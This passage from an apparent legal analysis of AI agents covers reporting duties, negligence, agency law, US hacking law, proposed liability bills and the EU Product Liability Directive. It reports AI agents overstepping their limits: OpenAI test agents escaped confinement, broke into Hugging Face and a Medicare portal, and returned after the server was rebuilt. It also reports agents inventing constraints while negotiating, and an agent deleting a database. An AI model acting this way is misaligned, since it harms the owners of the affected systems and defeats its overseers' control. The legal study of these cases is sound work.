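Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew, so a faster reporting deadline could have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI knew for 10 to 40 days before the government did, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have expired no later than 3 September. A 15-day deadline would have made a difference only if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August.

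An organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot close the weakness, replace exposed passwords or work out whose records the intruder could see. It may also lose evidence. If a portal's operator kept access logs for 60 days, the entries for 18 June would have disappeared in mid-August, and by September the operator would have had to rely on the intruder's account. Hugging Face was in a better position because it noticed the break-in itself and cut off the agents within days.

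Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would clearly have helped Australia. Unauthorised access that injures nobody falls below most of their reporting thresholds. Both laws also require reports to go to the regulator rather than the victim, so California's emergency office could have received a complete report on time without anyone in Canberra hearing about it. For intrusions into other people's computers, a duty to tell the affected organisation directly would help more than a shorter deadline for telling a regulator.

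### Voluntary guidance from Singapore

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, covers many of the agents that the AI Act leaves out. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles. Under this principle, developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents share a task, whoever orchestrates them has to keep their records coherent.

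For the purchasing agent, this would be much more useful than Article 12. The log would include the parameters of the payment, and the manufacturing company, whose agent passes payments to an outside firm's sub-agent, would be responsible for making the two logs fit together. However, the Consensus describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one. A company that ignores it faces no penalty, unless a court one day treats it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

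The report also claims that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This is too optimistic about the EU, where Article 12 requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tamper-evidence, and "appropriate" traceability may require much less than a full reconstruction.

### Whether anyone will read the reports

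Critics say these duties produce paperwork that nobody reads, and they are partly right. Agents' logs quickly become too long for a person to read, and OpenAI's test continued even after staff had read the alert of 27 June. A company with a two-day deadline may send a few cautious sentences written by its lawyers, and the authority receiving them may not have an engineer to ask follow-up questions. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary.

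The complaint is a weak argument against the duty to keep logs. Like flight recordings, a company's logs can be useful even if they are rarely consulted except after an accident, provided that someone can find the right entries when they are needed. Keeping them for six months costs little compared with running the agents.

This objection is stronger against incident reports, because their value depends on a reader who can compare incidents and act on them. OpenAI's agents were uploading packages to RubyGems in May, entered the Medicare portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. A regulator who had known about the first two incidents would have had good reason, before the third, to ask OpenAI how it confined its agents. But OpenAI learned of the Medicare access only in August, and it is not clear that either of the first two incidents would have met the legal thresholds for reporting.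 The larger problem may be that the laws produce too few reports, because they require them only after serious harm and miss the smaller failures that come before it.

If more of the reports were published, other developers could check their own systems for the same weaknesses, though some technical details would have to wait until the affected companies had fixed them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government at a Senate hearing on 30 September to tell the public more about unwanted agent behaviour, and that several senators agreed. The reporting duties seem worth having even in their present form, because a deadline at least forces someone inside the company to decide whether an incident was serious. They would be much more useful if the thresholds were lower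 and the office receiving the reports had enough staff.

### What a deployer must have in place

Suppose the manufacturing company does start using an agent to sort job applications, and the system is new enough to fall under the Act. As regards logs and incidents, it should have the following ready by 2 December 2027:

1. An up-to-date list of its AI systems and their uses. Without one, nobody may notice that a purchasing agent has started handling job applications.
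2. Logs it can retrieve. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems concerned or that someone knows how to get the logs out. The company should set retention to at least six months and have an employee practise retrieving one application's records.
3. A contract with the developer that gives the company access to logs on the developer's servers and a contact who answers at weekends.
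4. A named person who monitors the agent and has the authority to suspend it. IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not enough. The company needs to write down what should make this person intervene, whom she tells next and what happened each time the agent behaved abnormally.
5. An incident procedure with contact details for the developer and the authority. It should record when the company first became aware of the incident, because the outer deadlines depend on awareness.

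The company should also keep dated copies of the agent's instructions and rules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes versioned policies among the requirements for accountability, along with tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility.

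## Liability for careless building or use of an agent

The manufacturing company lost 40,000 euros in the invoice fraud, and the fraudster has disappeared. The company probably still owes the real supplier, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. Unless the company has a strict product liability claim, its chance of recovering the money from the agent's developer or anyone else depends mostly on whether that party was careless.

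### Negligence in the invoice fraud

A claimant in a negligence case generally has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Washington discussion of rogue agents, lists these elements.

People generally owe a duty of care to anyone their carelessness could foreseeably harm. A developer that sells an agent for paying invoices can foresee that a bad payment will cost its customer money. But courts are slower to recognise a duty when the only loss is financial, particularly between two companies that could have dealt with the risk in their contract. This obstacle would not have arisen if the agent had controlled the heating and let the pipes freeze, because the building would have been damaged. The company's claim against the developer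 for a stolen payment may depend mainly on what their contract says.

American courts sometimes judge whether someone took reasonable precautions by using a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a telephone call to confirm new bank details costs 15 euros in staff time, and that one in 500 notices of new details is fraudulent. With 40,000 euros at stake, each skipped call creates an expected loss of 80 euros, so skipping it is careless. If only one notice in 5,000 were fraudulent, the expected loss would be 8 euros, and the company could defend skipping the call. Courts rarely have such figures and also look at what similar businesses do. Many accounts departments make these calls routinely, so a manager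 who waives them weakens the company's position.

The developer's obvious precaution was to test the agent with forged invoices. If the agent often failed such tests, the developer looks careless for selling it without a fix or a warning.

No employee approved the payment in this case. If the company had required approval, an employee who never saw the account number could hardly have been careless about it. There would be a stronger case for calling her careless if her screen had shown the number with a warning that it was new. Even then, she might not have to compensate her employer. German courts, for example, do not require employees to do so for slight negligence.

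Causation is easy to show against the company, because a call to the supplier's old number would almost certainly have exposed the fraud. It is harder to show against the developer, because the missing warning about forged bank details made no difference if the company would have ignored it. The fraudster's crime doesn't usually excuse the other parties, since their precautions were meant to prevent fraud.

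Many legal systems let the court divide the loss according to fault. If the company were 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent, the developer would pay 12,000 euros. American courts have handled similar frauds that did not involve AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer paid about 736,000 dollars for 20 vehicles to a fraudster who had got into the seller's e-mail. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care, so that the trial court could divide the loss by their shares of the fault. A court could ask the same about the manufacturing company and its supplier, whose e-mail the fraudster may have read.

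### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

Companies act through people, and agency law determines when those people's acts bind the company. Suppose a company lets a clerk order up to 10,000 euros' worth of paper. Her order for 8,000 euros binds the company because she has actual authority, which comes from what the company told her. An order for 15,000 euros exceeds that authority, but a supplier who has filled such orders for years and never heard of the limit can probably still enforce the order. The clerk had apparent authority, which comes from what the company led the supplier to believe. Even without apparent authority, the company may be bound if it ratifies the order, which means approving it afterwards. If it learns that the order was over the limit and uses the paper anyway, it cannot later reject the order.

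In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and who owes that person loyalty. An AI agent in the clerk's place would not qualify, because software can't agree to anything or owe anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that software does not become a legal agent by looking and acting like one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

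The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed the deal. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. The paper would also apply apparent authority to AI systems, so that a company which presents its purchasing agent as able to place orders could not disown an order by saying the AI went too far. If the company gives the agent a broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best available terms, the company should bear the risk of how the agent carries it out.

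That risk includes lies by the agent. Gervais and Nay had AI agents negotiate contracts with each other in 100 sessions. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. A company is generally liable for false statements a human agent makes within the scope of her authority, so Gervais and Nay expect the same issue to arise with software. The experiment is weak evidence of how often agents lie, because an AI coding tool designed and ran it with little human direction and made the first evaluation of the results. It still shows that agents can lie without being told to.

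Liability for injuries to outsiders is more complicated. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer was careful. Dickinson Wright argues that treating software as a tool is bad for companies, because they cannot claim that a tool acted outside the scope of its work. That is true, but the owner of a tool is normally liable only for being careless. Gervais and Nay would treat the AI system more like an employee. This would often help victims, who would have to show that the agent did something wrongful within its task, but not that the company was careless in deploying it.

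### Air Canada and Workday

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

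Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect Moffatt to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

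The case was simple because the airline ran the chatbot, the customer relied on it and the loss was easy to calculate. According to an article on Mondaq, the decision does not bind American courts. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a company can escape responsibility by having software deal with its customers.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Under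 this theory the legal agent is Workday, a company that can consent, be sued and pay, and the software is only the tool it used.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. Employers normally have to answer claims under anti-discrimination law, but under the agency theory, other developers whose products make decisions for their customers may now have to defend those decisions in court.

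### What AB 316 takes away

California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, signed in October 2025 and now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the developer nor the deployer can therefore leave the victim with nobody to sue by blaming the software.

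The statute does not create strict liability, as the Mondaq article points out, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the invoice fraud had happened in California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the agent chose by itself to trust the fraudster's note, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice or that the company should have made the telephone call. The company would still have to prove every element of negligence.

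Much therefore depends on how courts distinguish the forbidden argument, that the AI acted on its own, from the permitted one, that the defendant could not have foreseen what it did. A defendant may try to present the first as the second. Courts should probably ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as Lauwaert and Oimann suggest for moral responsibility. Defendants could almost always show that they could not predict a language model's exact action, so if that were enough, AB 316 would change very little.

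### Break-ins that no human intended

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession. But prosecutors would struggle to bring a criminal case against OpenAI.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew at the time that they were doing so. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, would not rely on the CFAA as it stands, according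 to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it didn't know agents could do that. After several such incidents, in his view, a company that lets it happen again is at least acting knowingly. This overstates present law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from intending them to enter a particular one. His argument better supports recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

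Gervais and Nay favour recklessness because it concerns the human decision to run the system, which can be reckless even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. They add that deliberately avoiding knowledge can count as knowledge, so a company that refuses to test how its agents behave under pressure may not be able to use its ignorance as a defence. OpenAI's leaders apparently did not know what their staff had learned about the agents two weeks before the break-in, but courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew and attributed it to the company. A prosecutor could probably argue recklessness from these facts if the statute made reckless access itself a crime.

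It is also hard to say whose authorisation counts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Perplexity had designed Comet to do this, so intent was not the difficulty. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court first suspended the injunction and then ruled on the appeal on 5 August 2026, so the March order is a guide to the dispute but not to the current law. The dispute affects anyone who lets an agent use her accounts. If the website's refusal is decisive, a developer can face a hacking claim even though the account holder permitted the agent's access, but if her permission is enough, websites lose a powerful way to keep agents out.

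Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA if they lose at least $5,000, and states have their own hacking laws, but Dickinson Wright notes that these too generally require intentional or knowing conduct. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is testing such a claim in a suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. In response, OpenAI has pointed to its technical report on the incident and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, that case relies instead on consumer protection law, which covers unfair practices and exaggerated safety claims, and so largely avoids the question of who intended a break-in.

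### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Their bill would change what prosecutors have to prove about intent. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting such offences.

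In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing what its agents could do, because it was running a test of their hacking ability when they escaped. The dispute would have been about the safeguards, some of which OpenAI had switched off for the test. The bill would not help the manufacturing company, whose agent was deceived and did not hack anyone.

On operators, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the agent as acting recklessly, but software cannot consciously ignore a risk, as legal recklessness requires. The article quotes Hawley himself as referring to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". His wording sets a much clearer standard because a court can examine what the user knew and did.

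Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause. Third parties are people who have no contract with the developer, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages. Neither the CLAIM Act nor the senators' proposal is law. A discussion draft invites comments before its sponsor introduces a bill, and in November Dickinson Wright still described the senators' proposal as something that might pass.

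Supporters of liability argue mainly that it gives companies an incentive to be careful. Hawley predicts that companies will take more care in training their agents if they know they will be liable for what the agents do. He also thinks it unfair for executives to warn that their products may be out of control while avoiding responsibility for the damage. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly.

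President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee also stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Instead of new regulation, the White House had AI executives sign a commitment to internal controls and audits, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being morally bound, Krishnan reports. He is right that such a promise gives an injured party nothing to enforce. Competition with China is a better argument against slow approval procedures than against making a company pay for a break-in it could have prevented.

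The objection to criminal punishment is more serious. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent committed an unlawful act. The senators' bill also requires a lack of reasonable safeguards, so it does not quite do that. But "had reason to know" is the standard of negligence, and it could cover an engineer who honestly missed a danger that a more careful one would have seen. Compensation is appropriate for such a mistake, but prison seems hard to justify unless the person knew of the risk and ignored it. Gervais and Nay likewise want criminal law to remain a backstop.

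### Contracts that put the loss on the customer

Senators are trying to place liability on developers, but some developers use contracts to pass it to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a large provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the manufacturing company had accepted such terms, its claim against the developer for a share of the 40,000 euros might fail even if the developer had skipped an obvious test.

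These terms bind only the parties to the contract, so if the purchasing agent damaged a stranger's database, the stranger could still sue the developer. The developer might then try to recover the money from the company if the contract also included an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but a small one usually has to accept them or buy from someone else.

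Giving the customer some of the risk can be sensible. The manufacturing company decided what the agent could spend and whether a person had to approve new bank details, and the developer could not control either decision. But the company cannot retrain the model or inspect how the developer tested it, so a term that covers both kinds of failure leaves the company with some losses it could not have prevented. A better contract would make the company responsible for access and approvals, and the developer responsible for weaknesses that proper testing would have found.

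Legislators could also make the broadest terms unenforceable. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would have done so for terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The effect of such a rule would depend largely on which limits courts considered unreasonable.

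### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an individual inside the company who had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the individual absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

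One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over, though they were not used to flying by hand at that altitude. They made serious errors. Elish argues that focusing on those errors hides the role of automation, which had reduced the pilots' practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

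A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking away from the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez shared the blame, since watching the road was her job, but she was the only person to face criminal charges for a failure that also involved the system's design and Uber's decision to rely on one person to stay alert for hours.

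An employee who approves an agent's payments could easily be blamed for a fraud she had little chance of catching. If she has 240 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, with no breaks. She will see hundreds of correct payments for every fraudulent one and will learn to click quickly. When the company loses 40,000 euros, the log will show that she approved the payment, but it may not show who set her workload. Her approval is good evidence against her only if the screen showed her what had changed, she had time to check it, and she could refuse without trouble from her manager. An investigator should check all three conditions before accepting that she was at fault.

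### Two proposals for attribution

When an agent's conduct looks deliberate but no human intended it, courts need some way to decide how to treat it. Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

1. Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's actions went beyond what a human had told it to do.
2. Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
3. Inducement of reliance: whether its design encouraged people to trust it.
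4. Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
5. Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

The more strongly these factors are present, the better the case for treating the conduct as intentional and attributing it to the humans or companies behind the system. Areas of law can differ, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. The first two factors would be strongly present for OpenAI's agents, which found their own way onto the internet and went back after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. The case would be weak for the purchasing agent, which did roughly what its instructions allowed. The company or the developer could still be liable for negligence, which does not require intent.

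The factors have no weights, and no court has adopted them as a test. Opacity is especially hard to apply, because nobody can fully explain why any large language model produces a given output. Gervais and Nay make it more useful by suggesting that courts draw adverse inferences when a defendant controlled the deployment but cannot reconstruct what the system did. A company that kept no record of the agent's instructions could then lose a dispute over what those instructions were. This would give deployers a reason to keep good logs even where the EU's AI Act does not require them.

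Jordi Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard start from the law on dogs. They classify agents by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", meaning how closely an agent is tied to a responsible party who can control it (*Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Harvard Gazette).

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer |
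| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. An agent's access matters as much as how it tends to behave, because an agent with access to money is much more dangerous than one without it. The purchasing agent has a clear owner and can spend up to 50,000 euros at a time, so it is more like a pit bull than a Pomeranian, even though its work is routine.

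The dog framework is easier to use than the five factors, and a company could apply it before deploying an agent. It also doesn't require deciding what the agent intended, just as courts have for centuries made owners pay for bites without deciding what the dog intended. But it offers little guidance on the developer's liability. A dog's breeder rarely pays for a bite, but an agent's developer chose its training and objectives and may be the only party able to correct them. Gervais and Nay similarly reply to the animal analogy that nobody engineers an animal, whereas an AI system's conduct can be traced to design choices.

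Weinstock expects some agents to end up without an owner, either because too many layers of subagents separate them from any human or because an owner forgets an agent that keeps running. He notes that several academics have suggested such systems may one day need legal personhood so that someone could sue them. Gervais and Nay reject personhood, partly because it would let the humans in control shift blame onto the software. Personhood would also do little for a victim unless the system had its own money or insurance.

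For now, an agent with "no clear owner" usually has an owner whom nobody has identified yet. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, for example, had an operator all along, and someone pays for the computers that a "wolf" runs on. Better tracing would therefore help the victims of such agents more than creating a new kind of legal person.

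## Product liability and the proof of a defect

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so an injured person can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer isn't liable for every accident, though, since a kitchen knife can cut its owner without being defective. The injured person has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused her harm. Because she has the burden of proof, she loses if the evidence leaves either point open.

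A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, like a car with a missing bolt. Such defects are rare in software because the copies are identical. A design defect affects every copy. American courts test for a design defect by asking whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A failure to warn means the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger they needed to know about.

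Suppose a homeowner buys an AI agent to run her heating. While she is away in January, the agent switches the heating off and the pipes burst. If a stuck valve had caused the damage, an engineer could show the valve to the court. But an agent's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training, and usually nobody can identify a faulty one. One bad decision does not prove a defect, since every language model makes mistakes. The homeowner's expert would have to show that the agent makes this mistake more often than people are entitled to expect, or that the developer could have prevented it, for example with a fixed rule that keeps the heating on in a frost. The argument for a fixed rule is easier to make because a court can assess it without understanding the model.

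Causation is hard to prove if the defect only makes mistakes more frequent. If a sound version of the agent would wrongly switch off the heating on one winter night in 10,000, and the defective version does so on two, about half of the defective version's mistakes would have happened anyway. The homeowner therefore cannot show that the defect more likely than not caused the failure in her home. If the defective version failed on three nights in 10,000, the defect would account for two thirds of the failures, and she could meet that standard. American courts have faced the same problem with toxic chemicals, because some of the people exposed would have fallen ill anyway. Few claimants could work out such rates without the developer's data.

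### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes both points easier to prove. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries give the date as 9 December, which was in the original text until a correction in May 2026.)

The Directive counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes cloud software but not mere information such as an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who write code for a program like OpenClaw would therefore not be liable, but a company that sells a product containing their code could be.

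The homeowner may have several parties to sue. The Directive calls the agent's developer its "manufacturer".

| Party | When the homeowner can sue it |
|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | The agent was defective |
| Supplier of the underlying model | The model was defective and made the agent defective |
| Importer or authorised representative | The developer or model supplier is outside the EU |
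| Company that stores, packs or ships the product | As above, and there is no importer or representative in the EU |
| Company that substantially modifies the agent without the developer's consent | It then sells the agent or puts it into service |
| Retailer, and some online marketplaces | She cannot identify a liable party in the EU, and the seller does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

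A deployer is not on the list unless it also fills one of these roles. If a hotel bought the same agent and a guest fell on the ice from a burst pipe, the guest could sue the developer under the Directive, but to win a claim against the hotel she would normally have to show that it was negligent. A hotel that had built the agent for its own use would count as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but a software developer cannot if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The developer also stays fully liable if a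 third party such as a hacker contributed to the damage, although the injured person's own fault can reduce her compensation. Contract terms cannot limit the developer's liability to the injured person, so terms that make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes would not defeat the homeowner's claim.

Under one of the remaining defences, which could matter a great deal for AI, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, and Finland plans to continue excluding it. Where the defence is available, a developer might argue that nobody can discover every way in which a language model will fail. Courts should be reluctant to accept this argument. The test should be whether the general kind of failure was discoverable, as with foreseeability in negligence,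 and developers already know that models misread instructions and act on text planted by strangers.

None of this helps the manufacturing company with its 40,000 euros. The payment went out in September 2026, so the agent was on the market too early. The Directive also compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
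- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A payment to a fraudster is a purely financial loss, which is not on the list. Even a private person who lost her savings through an agent's mistaken transfer would probably have no claim under the Directive. Jason Lemkin, whose database was deleted, would probably have no claim either if a court considered his software project professional. The Directive covers the homeowner's floors, but contracts and negligence law will still govern most of the damage that business agents do.

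### Disclosure and presumptions

The homeowner may have little more than a plumber's bill and a thermostat reading. To get more evidence under Article 9, she has to sue and present enough to make her claim plausible. A reading that shows the heating went off during a frost would probably be enough. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

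Under Germany's draft law, this evidence may include design records, test materials, monitoring data and documents that the developer has to compile for the case (Mondaq, *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*). The final law also lets courts order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). This is useful in cases involving AI agents, because the agent's developer may not hold the logs of the company that runs the underlying model.

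Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Switching off the heating in a frost looks like an obvious malfunction, unless the homeowner had told the agent to save as much gas as possible. The agent's log would show whether she had. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the burst pipes, because such damage is typical of that kind of defect.

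The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a much lower standard. In Ireland, a claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more probable than not, which may be much the same as "likely". The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that the boiler had lost power.

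Each member state must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and another twelve had drafts. Germany, one of the twelve, published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government still promised to meet the deadline.

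A delay affects claimants because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot read a new presumption into a statute that clearly excludes it.

### The AI Liability Directive and the AI LEAD Act

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof when an AI system caused damage, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, but a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault led to the system's harmful output. Companies could have used these rules too. The Commission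 formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

The manufacturing company would have gained little from the withdrawn proposal. Its purchasing agent is not high-risk, so the company could not have used the disclosure rule, and a court could have presumed causation only if it found that causation was excessively difficult for the company to prove. The withdrawal matters more for someone harmed by a high-risk system in a way that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI recruitment agent.

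In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI by classifying AI systems as products. It would also create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could be liable as if it were the developer. Injured people and the federal and state attorneys general could sue. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

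Proving a defect would still be difficult under the bill. But American claimants need a rule like Article 9 less, because each side in a civil case can already demand relevant documents from the other. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when a company does not produce them.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system controls speed and steering but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

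The car had recorded what its cameras detected before the crash. Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded this "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion. The police took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre about two months later, but a technician told them the data was corrupted. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers, although Tesla later said in court that the data had been there all along.

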